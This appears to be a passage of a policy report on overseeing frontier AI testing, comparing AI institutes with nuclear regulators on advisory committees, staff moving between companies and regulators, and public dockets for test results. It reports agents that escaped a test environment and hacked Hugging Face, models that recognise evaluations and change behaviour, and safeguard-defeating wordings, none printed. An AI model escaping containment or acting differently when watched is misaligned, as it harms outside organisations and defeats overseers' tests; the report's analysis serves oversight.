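### National laboratories, universities and nonprofit evaluators

Governments can borrow some of the missing expertise. American national laboratories have supercomputers, staff with security clearances and long experience of nuclear and biological hazards, all of which a new agency would find difficult to copy. However, the Department of Energy owns the laboratories and also promotes AI, so an AI regulator that depended on them would rely on a promoter of the technology it regulates. Congress tried to solve the same problem in 1974 by giving the NRC its own research office.

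University researchers are further from government, but many depend on AI companies for funding or computing power. They are probably most useful for developing test methods, which they can often do on openly available models. Nonprofit evaluators such as METR have more experience with unreleased models. These evaluators can work quickly and publish independently of ministers, but a company can decline to renew their access. A regulator could hire them for particular tests and use its own powers to obtain the models, so the company would no longer control access.

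### The EU's scientific panel

The EU AI Act also provides for a scientific panel, the closest AI equivalent to the ACRS. The European Commission called for candidates in June 2025 and appointed 60 experts a year later, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They serve renewable two-year terms. At least four-fifths must come from the EU or associated European countries, with no more than three from any one country. The Commission also appoints the chair and vice-chair on the panel's recommendation.

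The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members, during their term, from working for an AI provider or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare any interests, including relevant ones of close family, and the declarations are public. The ban covers the expert but not the expert's employer, so someone who works for an evaluator that tests models under contract might still qualify.

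The panel's strongest power is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a possible systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger from the most capable models. An alert needs the support of a majority, 31 of the 60 members. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act on the alert or close it. Members can start work on an alert without permission, but the Commission pays them only for tasks that the AI Office requests, so an expert might spend weeks on an alert without pay.

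The panel also can't demand information directly. At least a third of its members must support a request, and the AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate. The panel must publish its opinions, except for trade secrets and other confidential material. The regulation doesn't require the AI Office to publish a reply, and it doesn't expressly require alerts to be published.

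The panel's first major case came from a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The EU is now investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the case raises the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from testing.

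The panel held a special meeting about these incidents on 9 October and then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information. The office asked both companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether any had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that on 23 November the members were still defining their first work on evaluations, cyber risk and loss of control. It mentions no qualified alert. This is a reasonable start for a panel less than six months old, but its influence has so far depended on whether the AI Office is willing to use its advice.

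A United Nations panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, reported on the Hugging Face incident sooner. Its 40 members published a brief on 21 September, announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel warned that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could reliably control AI agents. It can speak publicly without waiting for a regulator's request, but no regulator has to answer it. Yoshua Bengio, its co-chair, is also on the European Commission's list of EU panel members. Governments that set up more such committees will often compete for the same few people.

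### A statutory AI advisory committee

A government could combine the EU panel's right to raise alarms with the ACRS's practice of public letters and replies. The table shows one possible design.

| Feature | ACRS | EU scientific panel | Possible AI committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Up to 15 | Up to 60 | 12 |
| Term | Four years | Two years, renewable | Four years, staggered, renewable once |
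| Appointment | By the NRC's commissioners | By the European Commission | By the government, from a list drawn up by scientific academies |
| Required reviews | Every new reactor application | None | New test methods and models with new dangerous capabilities |
| Own topics | Limited since 2025 | Yes, but unpaid | Yes, and paid |
| Reply to advice | Staff publish one | No duty to publish one | Published within 14 days |

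The committee should not review every model, because AI companies may release several a year, many of them small improvements, whereas reactor designs stay in use for decades. The law could require a review when the testing body first finds that a model has reached a new level of danger, such as the ability to break into well-defended networks without help. The committee could choose any other cases itself, as Bowen and colleagues recommend for the ACRS.

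An AI advisory committee would also have to work much faster than the ACRS. For recent large reactor licences, the ACRS took an average of two and a half months to report after the staff finished their draft evaluation. An AI company could release a model and begin training its successor in that time. The committee could save time by approving the test methods in advance, in public meetings. For each new model, it would then only need to check whether the testers had followed those methods and drawn sensible conclusions, and it might have two weeks to report.

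The testing body or regulator would then have to accept each recommendation or publicly explain why not. It would keep the final decision, so the committee could not block a release or order one. Details that would help an attacker could go in a confidential annex. The ACRS closes parts of many meetings to protect companies' information, but it closed only about 7% of its meetings completely over four recent years. If a company or official withheld evidence, the published letter should mention it.

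Britain could set up such a committee before it had an AI regulator, and the committee could address its letters to both AISI and the technology secretary. The secretary would at least have to explain a decision to do nothing. In the EU, the Commission could probably amend its own regulation on the panel to add a duty to reply and payment for alerts. The cost would be small for AISI, since the ACRS's yearly spending is less than a tenth of AISI's budget. That spending is more than half of the American institute's budget, so Congress would need to provide extra money, or the committee's funding would come out of the budget for the testing it was supposed to review.

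## Staff who come from AI companies and return to them

An AI testing body and the companies it tests recruit from the same small group of specialists. Nguyen and colleagues write that the scarcest resource for a new American oversight body is people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way, and that this expertise is increasingly concentrated in the private sector. Many of a public institute's testers will therefore have worked for an AI company, and many will later get a job offer from one.

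### What rules on changing jobs can prevent

Officials may go easy on an AI company they hope to join. They may favour a former employer out of loyalty or because they still own its shares. Even officials who favour no company may share the industry's assumptions about which dangers are serious and how much testing is enough.

| Rule | Favours to a future employer | Ties to a past employer | Shared assumptions |
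|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling-off period after leaving | Reduces the risk, if it covers taking the job | No effect | No effect |
| Waiting period before joining | No effect | Gives loyalties time to fade | Little effect |
| Recusal (staying out of certain cases) | Helps once job talks have begun | Helps while it lasts | No effect |
| Ban on holding shares | No effect | Removes the financial tie but not the loyalty | No effect |
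| Bar on returning to a promotional ministry | Helps if the ministry is the likely employer | No effect | Slight, as staff spend longer at the regulator |

None of these rules does much about the assumptions officials share with their former employers, because the officials sincerely hold them. Former company staff don't all think alike, and some go into government because they disagreed with their employer about safety. The best remedy is to hire people with different backgrounds. Japan's nuclear regulator did this in 2014 when it took in 384 staff from its technical support organisation, according to The Japan Times' *NRA adds 384 staff from defunct agency* (2014).

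American federal ethics rules deal mostly with past employers and money. For a year after joining, officials should normally stay out of specific matters that involve a former employer, unless their agency authorises an exception. A criminal statute also forbids them from working on a matter in which they, their spouse or a company they are negotiating to join has a financial interest. The NRC goes further and bars many of its staff from owning shares in companies on a list that includes reactor operators.

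The rules are looser for officials who leave. They may never represent a company before the government on a specific case they handled personally, and senior officials may not lobby their old agency on any matter for a year. But they can usually take a job with a company they oversaw. A tester who stops work on a company's models when job talks begin can join that company as soon as the talks end, and can advise it behind the scenes.

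AISI's staff are civil servants, so Britain's Business Appointment Rules apply to them. For up to two years after leaving, they may need approval for a job related to their official work, and the government can impose a waiting period or a ban on lobbying. The government has few ways to punish former staff who ignore these conditions. European Commission officials, including those in the AI Office, must similarly notify the Commission of new jobs for two years after leaving, and it can forbid a job that conflicts with its interests.

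### Japan's no-return rule

Before the Fukushima accident, Japanese officials routinely moved between the nuclear regulator, NISA, and the rest of its parent ministry, METI. An official who expected to return to METI in a few years had good reason not to obstruct its policies.

The government promised a "no-return rule" for the new regulator but at first planned to apply it to only seven senior posts out of 485, as Sekine reported in February 2012 in *METI ties to continue at new nuclear regulatory agency*. METI employees on loan to NISA were expected to fill more than 70% of the posts, and the government apparently feared that they would refuse to join if they could never return to METI. The new agency planned to hire just 12 people of its own in its first year.

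The law the Diet passed in June 2012 was stricter. It barred all staff of the regulator's secretariat from transferring to government bodies responsible for promoting nuclear energy, but allowed exceptions for compelling reasons during the first five years. This wording left some room for a posting to another part of the same ministry.

By 2015 the secretariat was short of experienced staff. Its head, Yasuhiro Shimizu, told the Cabinet Secretariat in *Reply on the Three-Year Review* (2015) that he saw no prospect of finding enough mid-career officials. He warned that the shortage could eventually harm safety, and he wanted a steady supply of people from other ministries. He also thought the regulator needed to clarify which bodies the rule covered, and whether staff could move to them after first taking a post elsewhere. According to JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association, the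 regulator's advisers said the rule made it harder to hire highly qualified people.

A rule about jobs also can't stop officials from cooperating while they are in their posts. In July 2022 the secretariat's staff began private talks with METI's energy agency about letting reactors run longer. The regulator's commissioners did not tell staff to arrange a hearing with METI on the subject until late September. The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC), a campaign group, published internal documents about the talks on 21 December, and the secretariat confirmed them six days later.

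Matsukubo (2023) adds in *The Prior Discussions on Extending Reactor Lifetimes*, a CNIC briefing, that a secretariat official collected new copies of the energy agency's papers at a Tokyo railway station in January. The secretariat had thrown away its own copies on the grounds that they had handwritten notes on them.

The regulator's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, said at a Nuclear Regulation Authority press conference (2022) that he had found no conduct serious enough to damage its independence, but he ordered staff to publish their meetings with the organisations that the no-return rule covers. The order was a sensible addition because the rule removes one reason for officials to please METI but does not show whether they are doing so.

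Japan's rule restricting moves back to the ministries also does not mention companies. CNIC's *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence* (January 2026) reported that employees on loan from nuclear companies and their subcontractors were working in the regulator's licensing departments. They may not handle work related to their own company. They are a small share of the regulator's 1,064 staff, but their number has grown considerably since 2012.

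An earlier Japanese rule suggests that such restrictions may also weaken with time. When the Financial Services Agency became independent of the Finance Ministry in 1998, its most senior officials were not supposed to return to the ministry, but Sekine reports that one did in 2009.

### Moves between AI companies and the institutes

AISI recruited from AI companies from the start. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that the institute "poached big-name researchers" from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, had led research teams at both companies before joining in early 2024. Jade Leung, who was its chief technology officer when TIME interviewed her, worked on AI governance at OpenAI until 2023.

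In April 2024 the Commerce Department also chose a former AI company employee, Paul Christiano, as the American institute's head of AI safety. He had run OpenAI's language model alignment team and had left the company about three years earlier, so the ordinary one-year recusal had long expired. The law on financial interests has no such time limit and would have applied to any shares he still held.

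Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, made the clearest move in the other direction. She left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic later that year. In August 2024, under her leadership, the institute had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI at the same time to test their models before release. Since both companies signed, the Anthropic agreement is not evidence of favouritism. Still, federal rules generally allow the head of a testing body to leave and, within months, join a company whose models the body tests, and the public has no way to tell whether the prospect of such a job affected any decision.

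The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 disagreed about how much the revolving door mattered. Their examples came from politics. Cédric O, a former senior French official, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption in the EU AI Act that would have helped it. A top aide to the Senate majority leader became a policy executive at Microsoft. One interviewee also described government posts that depend on outside funding, which companies can help provide. Staff in these posts may be useful, but a congressional interviewee thought that having more technical staff sometimes made offices less likely to propose the strictest rules.

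### The pay gap

In 2025 AISI advertised research posts at £65,000 to £145,000 a year. Anthropic advertised many research engineering posts in the United States that year at $315,000 to $560,000 (roughly £235,000 to £420,000), excluding shares. The maximum salary on the ordinary US federal pay scale was $195,200. Pay at the companies has probably risen since, and early employees' shares may be worth far more than their salaries.

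The pay gap makes a cooling-off period expensive for staff. Suppose an engineer who could earn £300,000 at an AI company takes a £120,000 post at an institute for two years, giving up £360,000 in salary. An unpaid one-year ban on working for AI companies afterwards would cost up to £300,000 more, nearly doubling the loss. If the institute kept paying the engineer's salary that year, the extra loss would fall to £180,000. Recusal during job talks would cost the engineer nothing.

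Higher salaries would make recruitment easier and company offers less tempting, though a government couldn't match the shares that companies offer. Raising the pay of 100 technical staff from £120,000 to £300,000 would cost £18 million a year, or 27% of AISI's budget. AISI could afford this for a few specialists but hardly for everyone. The American institute could afford much less, since its whole $10 million budget would employ only 25 people at $400,000 each, with nothing left for computers.

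### Does good testing depend on people from AI companies?

The case against strict rules rests on three premises:

1. Testing frontier models well requires frontier skill.
2. People learn that skill mainly inside AI companies.
3. Strict limits on moving between companies and institutes reduce the number of people who will take the job.

Each of the three claims is partly true. If all three were fully true, an institute would have to choose between less capable staff and weaker protection against conflicts of interest.

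Some tests of AI models require more frontier AI skill than others. Irving told TIME that AISI can test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon by asking it for detailed advice about a harmless virus. Judging the answer takes a good biologist, who need not have worked at an AI company. Studying a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, is much more specialised. TIME reported in January 2025 that AISI lacked the expertise, equipment and access to do this, and that such work was mostly done inside the major companies.

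The second premise depends partly on how much access institutes have. Irving thought some experiments could be done only at the companies "at least with the current level of access", which suggests that institutes with better access could teach more of the work themselves. Public institutes also develop their own skills. In May 2024, AISI released an open-source testing tool that businesses and other governments now use. Nonprofit evaluators such as METR also train people on real models, though universities often lack the computing power to do so.

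Specialists can take a long time to train, as Japan's nuclear regulator found. It began recruiting its own graduates in 2014 and gave them two years of introductory training, including work at its local inspection offices. A year later it still badly needed mid-career staff, because training could not quickly replace ten years' experience. In *Human Resource Development in Nuclear Regulation* (January 2026), Yamanaka was still worried about the supply of recruits. Fewer students were choosing nuclear subjects, and his figures showed 140 successful candidates for 262 planned posts for digital, electrical and electronic specialists.

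An AI institute has some advantages over a nuclear regulator in training its own staff. AI attracts plenty of students, and few people in the field have ten years of relevant experience. But a two-year course would be partly out of date by the time anyone finished it, so trainees would need to learn by working on current models. AISI could probably train most of its junior testers this way, while still hiring some senior researchers from companies.

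The evidence for the third premise also comes mostly from Japan, where officials repeatedly blamed the no-return rule for recruitment problems. But those officials had an interest in loosening the rule, and Sekine notes that nuclear power had become a less attractive career after the accident. There is no good count of the people who turned down a job because of the rule. A lifetime bar on returning to one's old ministry is much harsher than a one-year recusal, so the Japanese case is weak evidence about milder rules.

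The dilemma is therefore most serious for the few senior posts that require experience of how companies build and study their models. For other staff, an institute can set fairly strict rules, particularly on shareholdings and recusal, because these rules don't stop anyone from working in the field.

### Evaluators who own shares

Evaluators who own shares in an AI company can have a direct financial interest in the results of its tests. If an evaluator owns £1 million of a company's shares and a critical report lowers the share price by 5%, the evaluator loses £50,000, which is several months' pay at AISI.

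The most detailed discussion of this problem concerns private auditors. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend that a lead auditor hold no direct shares in the company under audit, but that other team members be allowed to keep theirs if they disclose them. They accept this compromise because many frontier AI experts own such shares, and excluding all of them could leave too few qualified auditors.

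Brundage and colleagues also want cooling-off periods for people who move in either direction between auditors and companies. If a long period would exclude too many people, a recent company employee could work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical task instead of leading the audit. They recognise that the lead auditor might then lead in name only, while the subcontractor did all the real work. They argue that requiring lead auditors to sign their findings would discourage this, and signatures have improved results in financial auditing.

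The rule for the rest of the team is the weak point, because disclosing a conflict does not remove it, and a specialist who runs the decisive test may affect the result more than the person who signs the report. A public institute should therefore apply the ban on shares to anyone who designs a test, interprets its results or edits the findings. People who only maintain equipment or advise on a narrow point could disclose their shares instead.

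Selling the shares may be difficult. Brundage and colleagues note that many frontier companies are private, so former employees can't always sell at short notice. Companies that go public often restrict sales by staff for some months afterwards. A large sale can also bring a large tax bill. American officials who have to sell can get a certificate that lets them postpone capital gains tax if they reinvest in government bonds or diversified funds. Other governments could offer the same relief.

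Until staff sell their shares in an AI company, recusal from work involving that company is safer than a blind trust, in which a trustee manages the assets without telling the owner what they are. A trust that starts with shares in a single company isn't blind until the trustee sells them, because the owner knows what it holds. Diversified funds are less of a concern because, although many contain shares in AI companies, one test result would hardly change their value.

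### Secondments and different rules for leaders

A government could also borrow staff from companies for a fixed term. This would avoid much of the pay problem if the companies continued to pay them, but the staff would return to the same employers afterwards. That can be awkward, as a small case in Japan shows. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *On a Breach of the Re-employment Rules* (2017) reported that a researcher on loan from a public research institute had followed the institute's instructions to apply for a better post there before the secondment ended. This broke the ban on officials seeking certain jobs, and the regulator gave the researcher a caution.

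Recusal works less well for AI secondees than for nuclear ones. An engineer on loan from OpenAI could avoid testing OpenAI's models, but testing Anthropic's would reveal a competitor's secrets to someone with a reason to judge that competitor harshly. If the engineer also avoided the few other frontier companies, there would be no frontier models left to test. Company secondees would be more useful for building general testing tools. Universities and nonprofit groups could supply secondees for the tests themselves, if the institute checked who funded their research.

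Among permanent staff, leaders should face stricter rules than engineers. Leaders decide which models to test and what to publish, and their government contacts are valuable to companies. Engineers have less influence over those choices, and colleagues can repeat their tests. A reasonable rule would give departing directors and heads of testing a year's full pay, during which they could not join any company the institute had recently tested. If five people on £145,000 left such posts each year, this would cost £725,000, about 1% of AISI's budget. Engineers could move immediately, as long as they reported job talks with a company as soon as the talks began and handed over any work on its models.

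## Public dockets and confidential model testing

Rules on officials' jobs and shareholdings remove some reasons to favour a company, but outsiders still can't tell whether officials favoured it anyway. A docket, the public file of a regulatory case, lets them check by comparing what the company asked for with what the regulator's experts found and what the regulator decided.

### How the NRC's docket works

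The NRC gives each licence application a docket number and publishes the documents filed under it in an online library called ADAMS. Its regulations require correspondence about a licence to be public unless a listed exemption applies. The file for a reactor includes the application, the staff's questions, the company's answers and the staff's safety evaluation, so a reader can follow a technical concern from the first question to the final decision.

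Under the Atomic Energy Act, anyone whose interests a licence may affect can ask for a hearing. For a new reactor, the NRC generally presumes that this includes people who live within 50 miles. Anyone who asks must raise at least one specific objection, called a contention, and support it with facts or expert opinion. A board of three judges, usually a lawyer and two technical experts, decides whether to hear it.

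The Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976 requires federal agencies led by a board or commission to announce their meetings, normally a week ahead, and to hold them in public unless an exemption applies. NRC commissioners often vote in writing instead, and the agency publishes those votes. The Act does not cover a body with a single director, so it would not open CAISI's meetings even if Congress made CAISI independent.

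In a contested NRC case, nobody outside the agency may privately lobby the commissioners or judges about the disputed issues. A commissioner who receives such a message must put it in the public file. NRC staff who argue for one side at a hearing can't privately advise the commissioners about those issues either. In 1993 a federal appeals court held, in a case about endangered species, that a similar ban covered the president and White House staff. Companies can still talk to the staff who review their applications, but the NRC usually opens those meetings to the public.

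A company that wants to protect a trade secret must mark the relevant passages, supply a redacted version for publication and explain in a sworn statement what harm disclosure would do. The NRC then checks whether the company has kept the information confidential, whether it is available elsewhere, and whether competitors would gain substantially from it. Even if the answers favour the company, the NRC can publish the information when the public's need to understand a decision outweighs the commercial harm.

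Security information has stricter rules. Only people who have passed a background check and need the information for a specific purpose may read the detailed plans for guarding a reactor. Objectors can apply for access if they need it to prepare for a hearing.

### The licensing of Vogtle 3 and 4

Southern Nuclear applied in March 2008 to build and run two more reactors at its Vogtle plant in Georgia. The NRC accepted the application for review in May and published a notice of hearing rights in September. The notice gave people ten days to request any confidential documents they needed to write an objection. Environmental groups petitioned for a hearing in November.

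The licensing board agreed to hear only one of their objections, which was that Southern had not explained where it would keep low-level radioactive waste if no disposal site would take it. Southern added a storage plan to its application, and the board dismissed the objection in May 2010.

The NRC's advisory committee, the ACRS, published its letter on the project in January 2011, and the staff finished their safety evaluation that August. In September the commissioners questioned the staff and the company in public for two days, because the law required a hearing before licensing any new reactor, even if no objections remained. They approved the licence four to one in February 2012. The chairman, Gregory Jaczko, dissented because his colleagues would not make the licence conditional on safety changes prompted by the Fukushima accident. The objectors sued the NRC and lost in 2013.

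Openness did not change the decision and improved the application only modestly, but anyone could read Jaczko's dissent alongside the majority's reasons and the staff's analysis. The public file left out the plant's security plan and some details of the reactor design, and readers could see where the omissions were.

### Limits on the NRC's openness

Few objectors reach a full hearing. In 1989 the NRC raised the standard for admitting contentions, the specific issues an objector wants heard. In 2004 it moved most cases to simpler hearings in which the judges ask most of the questions and the parties have no automatic right to cross-examine witnesses. Objectors also need engineers and lawyers early in the case, and they rarely win. In January 1984 a board refused to authorise an operating licence for the Byron plant in Illinois because it doubted the quality of its construction, but it approved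 the plant nine months later.

After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC took its whole website offline and restored it without many documents that it thought could help terrorists. From 2004, for the same reason, it also withheld almost everything about two factories that handled highly enriched uranium. In March 2006 about 35 litres of uranium solution leaked at one of them, in Erwin, Tennessee, and could have started a nuclear chain reaction. The policy kept the leak from the public, including people who lived nearby, for more than a year, until the NRC disclosed it in its annual report to Congress. The NRC dropped the policy in 2007.

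The changes of 2025 and 2026 reduce openness in other ways. In his May 2025 order on NRC reform, President Trump told the agency to streamline its public hearings. Reactors that companies build on federal land without NRC review have no NRC docket. NPR reported in January 2026 that the Department of Energy had rewritten its safety rules for such reactors and shared the new rules with the companies without publishing them.

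### What the American testing centre publishes

In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly published the results of pre-release tests on named models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Since then, the American centre's public reports have mostly been about Chinese models.

The centre continued to test American models in private. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, but the announcement did not list them. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none, and the agreements allowed testing in classified facilities. Non-disclosure agreements cover such access, according to Nguyen and colleagues, and each company decides whether to grant it for each release.

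Even the announcement was online only briefly and was missing from the Commerce Department's website on 11 May, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026).

Members of both parties objected to the June order to stop publishing test reports. Republican senator Budd (2026) asked the White House to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible", arguing that published findings help other researchers and steer businesses away from unsafe Chinese models.

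The halt was not complete at first. On 8 July CAISI released its 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a Chinese model that anyone can download. Two weeks later, UK AISI and CAISI released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on another Chinese model. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. The assessment does not name those American models, so readers cannot tell which companies built them.

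In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked the Commerce Secretary to justify blocking the reports and removing the information about testing agreements. He was mainly worried about Chinese models. The centre had reportedly stopped publishing its findings on censorship and propaganda in those models, although it was supposed to publish such evaluations "as appropriate" under the administration's own AI plan.

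ABC News reported that by November the centre had stopped publishing its research. It still publishes guidance on methods, and on 24 November it invited comments on a draft guide to measuring how much AI adds to what people can do, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Outsiders can therefore comment on how the government should run such tests without seeing the results of its past tests.

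There may be good security reasons for the halt, or officials may have wanted to spare American companies embarrassment. The pattern of publication fits both explanations, and the administration has not published its reasons, so outsiders cannot tell which is right.

### The withheld testing framework

The rules for the government's new testing programme are secret too. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. Participating companies may give the government a model up to 30 days before they first release it to selected "trusted partners". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standards and decides which models meet them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because nobody outside the process can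 catch a mistake.

The nonprofit group Protect Democracy sued in September under the Freedom of Information Act for the text of the finished framework, the names of the participants and the legal basis (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the government's first response, later that month, was 132 pages with nearly all the substance blacked out.

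The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration still declined to produce the main documents, as reported in The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October it told Protect Democracy that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's list:

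| Withheld records | Pages | Grounds claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The framework itself, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity law, and internal deliberation or legal advice |
| Draft executive order discussing legal authority | 7 | Internal deliberation or legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners | 46 | National security, the cybersecurity law and confidential business information |

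Some of this secrecy is easy to defend, since a list of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking tool would help foreign spies. Withholding the entire framework is harder to justify, because it sets the rules that companies are supposed to follow.

The NRC faced a similar problem when it described the attackers a nuclear plant must be able to repel. Its published regulation refers to several well-trained attackers with automatic weapons, possible help from an insider, vehicle bombs and cyberattacks, but the number of attackers and the details of their equipment are confidential. The administration could likewise publish the testing procedure, the officials responsible and the kinds of ability that count as dangerous, while keeping the test questions and exact thresholds secret.

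In a letter, five Democratic senators described how the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models (U.S. Senate, 2026). Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in time and had to shut off both models for everyone. The government and the company then negotiated privately for eighteen days. The senators asked how officials record the model changes they demand, including those they demand informally. They requested an unclassified answer, with a classified annex only if necessary.

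### What AISI publishes

Britain's AISI is more open about results. On 1 December 2026 it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which reports results on its hardest simulated company network. Both models, made by OpenAI, broke into the network without human help in every completed run, while the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had not planted a way in, so the models had to find their own.

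UK AISI also explained why the results might overstate the danger. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Reporting the error was good practice, because readers could not have discovered it from the scores.

A report of this kind still contains less than an NRC docket. It covers a test that AISI chose to publish, and no public register lists the other tests it has run. A company's earlier drafts, comments and requests for changes are not public either. Readers therefore can't tell whether AISI left out a worse result or softened a sentence. All three models in the December report came from OpenAI, and AISI expects to test other companies' models later. A docket would show whether it had already asked for them.

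Test results can also stay internal for a long time. In a 2026 comparison of downloadable models, the AI Security Institute (AISI) cited internal tests it had run in 2025. Caution may well have justified the delay, but neither AISI nor its American counterpart has to record a reason for such delays.

### The case for secrecy

The most serious objection to publishing test results is that some findings are dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues point out that inspections of stockbrokers have never produced information that was a national security asset, whereas AI tests soon will. A body with access to every leading company's unreleased models would also be an obvious target for spies.

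The NRC stages mock attacks on nuclear plants, and Congress requires it to report the results every year in classified and unclassified versions. The public version gives the number of exercises and failures without naming the plants that failed. An AI body could publish similar totals, but they would hide companies' identities less well. The NRC tests about 20 sites a year, so readers can't easily guess which one failed. If an institute reported one failure among six AI companies, the timing would often reveal which company failed.

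The comparison with nuclear plants fails when a published test result would itself let readers cause harm. Someone who reads that a reactor has a weak valve still has to get past the guards to exploit it. But if a tester publishes a sentence that switches off a model's safeguards, anyone with an account can type it in. Working cyberattacks and biological instructions are just as easy to copy, and no redaction would make them safe to publish while keeping them informative.

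Software security offers a better precedent for such findings. Researchers who discover a flaw usually tell the manufacturer first and publish the details once there is a fix, or after a fixed period such as 90 days. This works for models that a company runs on its own computers, but it works badly for downloadable models because the company can't repair copies that other people already have.

Trade secrets are easier to handle. The NRC's test would suit AI with few changes, since a company could identify the passages it wanted to protect and explain how disclosure would cause harm. Details of a model's design or training would often qualify for protection, but the fact that its safeguards failed would not, because the public needs to know about it and a competitor could do little with it. Launch dates are valuable as secrets for only a few weeks.

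Nuclear practice is least helpful on how to keep companies willing to share information. A reactor operator must submit even embarrassing documents to get a licence, but an AI company that disliked a report could refuse the next test.

AISI publishes results and still gets access, which suggests that this risk is manageable. But OpenAI may not have minded AISI's December report much, because a company can present a high hacking score as evidence of a capable model. A report that its safeguards are easy to defeat has no such benefit. An institute that depends on companies' goodwill may also avoid publishing reports that could damage it. It should therefore agree publication rules with all companies before testing starts, so that publishing a bad result doesn't look hostile.

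### A tiered docket for AI tests

A docket for AI tests could separate information by how much harm it might do and for how long.

| Part of the docket | Contents | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The company, the dangers tested, the dates, and what access the testers requested and received | Everyone, within two working days of the end of the test |
| Report | The model's name, results, methods in outline, the company's comments and any changes it made | Everyone, on the day of release or 90 days after the test, whichever is earlier |
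| Restricted file | Transcripts, working attacks, ways around safeguards, biological details and trade secrets | Cleared reviewers and designated legislators at once, and the public if the danger passes |

The notice would identify an unreleased model only by a number, so competitors would learn little more than that the company had something to test. The 90-day limit matters because a company may use a powerful model internally and never release it. Each notice could fit on one page, so the American centre's first 40 evaluations would have required about 40 pages.

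The testing body should publish, without waiting for a lawsuit, a list of every omission from the public report. Each entry should give the type and length of the document, the reason for withholding it, the official who decided, and a date for reviewing the decision. Protect Democracy received a list much like this from the White House, but only after a lawsuit.

The law should let a passage stay secret only if it would help someone cause serious harm, meets the NRC's test for trade secrets, or would expose an intelligence source. Embarrassment to a company or a minister would not be enough. If only part of a document was dangerous, the testing body would have to publish the rest.

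The testing body's director should make these decisions. A minister could overrule the director on national security grounds, but only in writing, and the docket would record the override. The docket should also log conversations about an unfinished report between the testing body's staff and the company or officials outside the body. Companies need to see drafts because they can correct mistakes and spot dangerous details, so a complete ban on private contact like the NRC's would go too far. A log would still have shown whether White House officials discussed particular findings with CAISI's staff.

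Someone outside the testing body has to check that the restricted file contains only what it should. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that research centres funded by the Defense Department, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the government's classified AI evaluations. These centres have secure buildings and suitable staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not rely on AI companies for money. However, they depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. A few members of a statutory advisory committee, with security clearance and fixed terms, would be more independent of the government.

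In the United States, the congressional intelligence committees could read the restricted file. In Britain, the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament already handles secret material, though Parliament would probably have to extend the committee's remit to cover AISI.

Publication can't correct a misleading test. Rost argues that disclosure works well against trade secrecy but much less well when a model can recognise an evaluation and change its behaviour. Even a full transcript would then show behaviour that isn't typical of the model. The test report should at least explain how the testers checked for this and what they found.

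### A pre-release test in the tiered docket

Suppose a company plans to release a model on 1 June and gives it to AISI from 4 to 17 May. AISI asks for a version with safeguards, a version without them, and access to the model's internal reasoning. The company supplies both versions but refuses access to the reasoning. The version without safeguards breaks into a well-protected simulated network in 7 of 10 attempts. The testers also find a wording that gets the version with safeguards to help with an attack in 8 of 10 attempts.

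On 19 May AISI publishes the notice. Readers learn that AISI tested an unnamed model from this company for 14 days, that the tests covered cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that the company refused one kind of access. They don't yet learn the results, but the cleared reviewers receive everything the same day.

AISI also sends the company a draft of the report. The company asks it to remove the words that defeated the safeguards, a description of how its safety filter works, and the 8-out-of-10 figure. AISI agrees to the first request because the words are dangerous and to the second because the description is a trade secret. It refuses the third because the company argues only that the figure would damage its reputation.

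The company then improves the filter, and in a repeat test on 29 May the words work in only 1 of 10 attempts. The report comes out with the model on 1 June and includes all three figures. It also has two entries like these:

| Withheld item | Reason | Next review |
|---|---|---|
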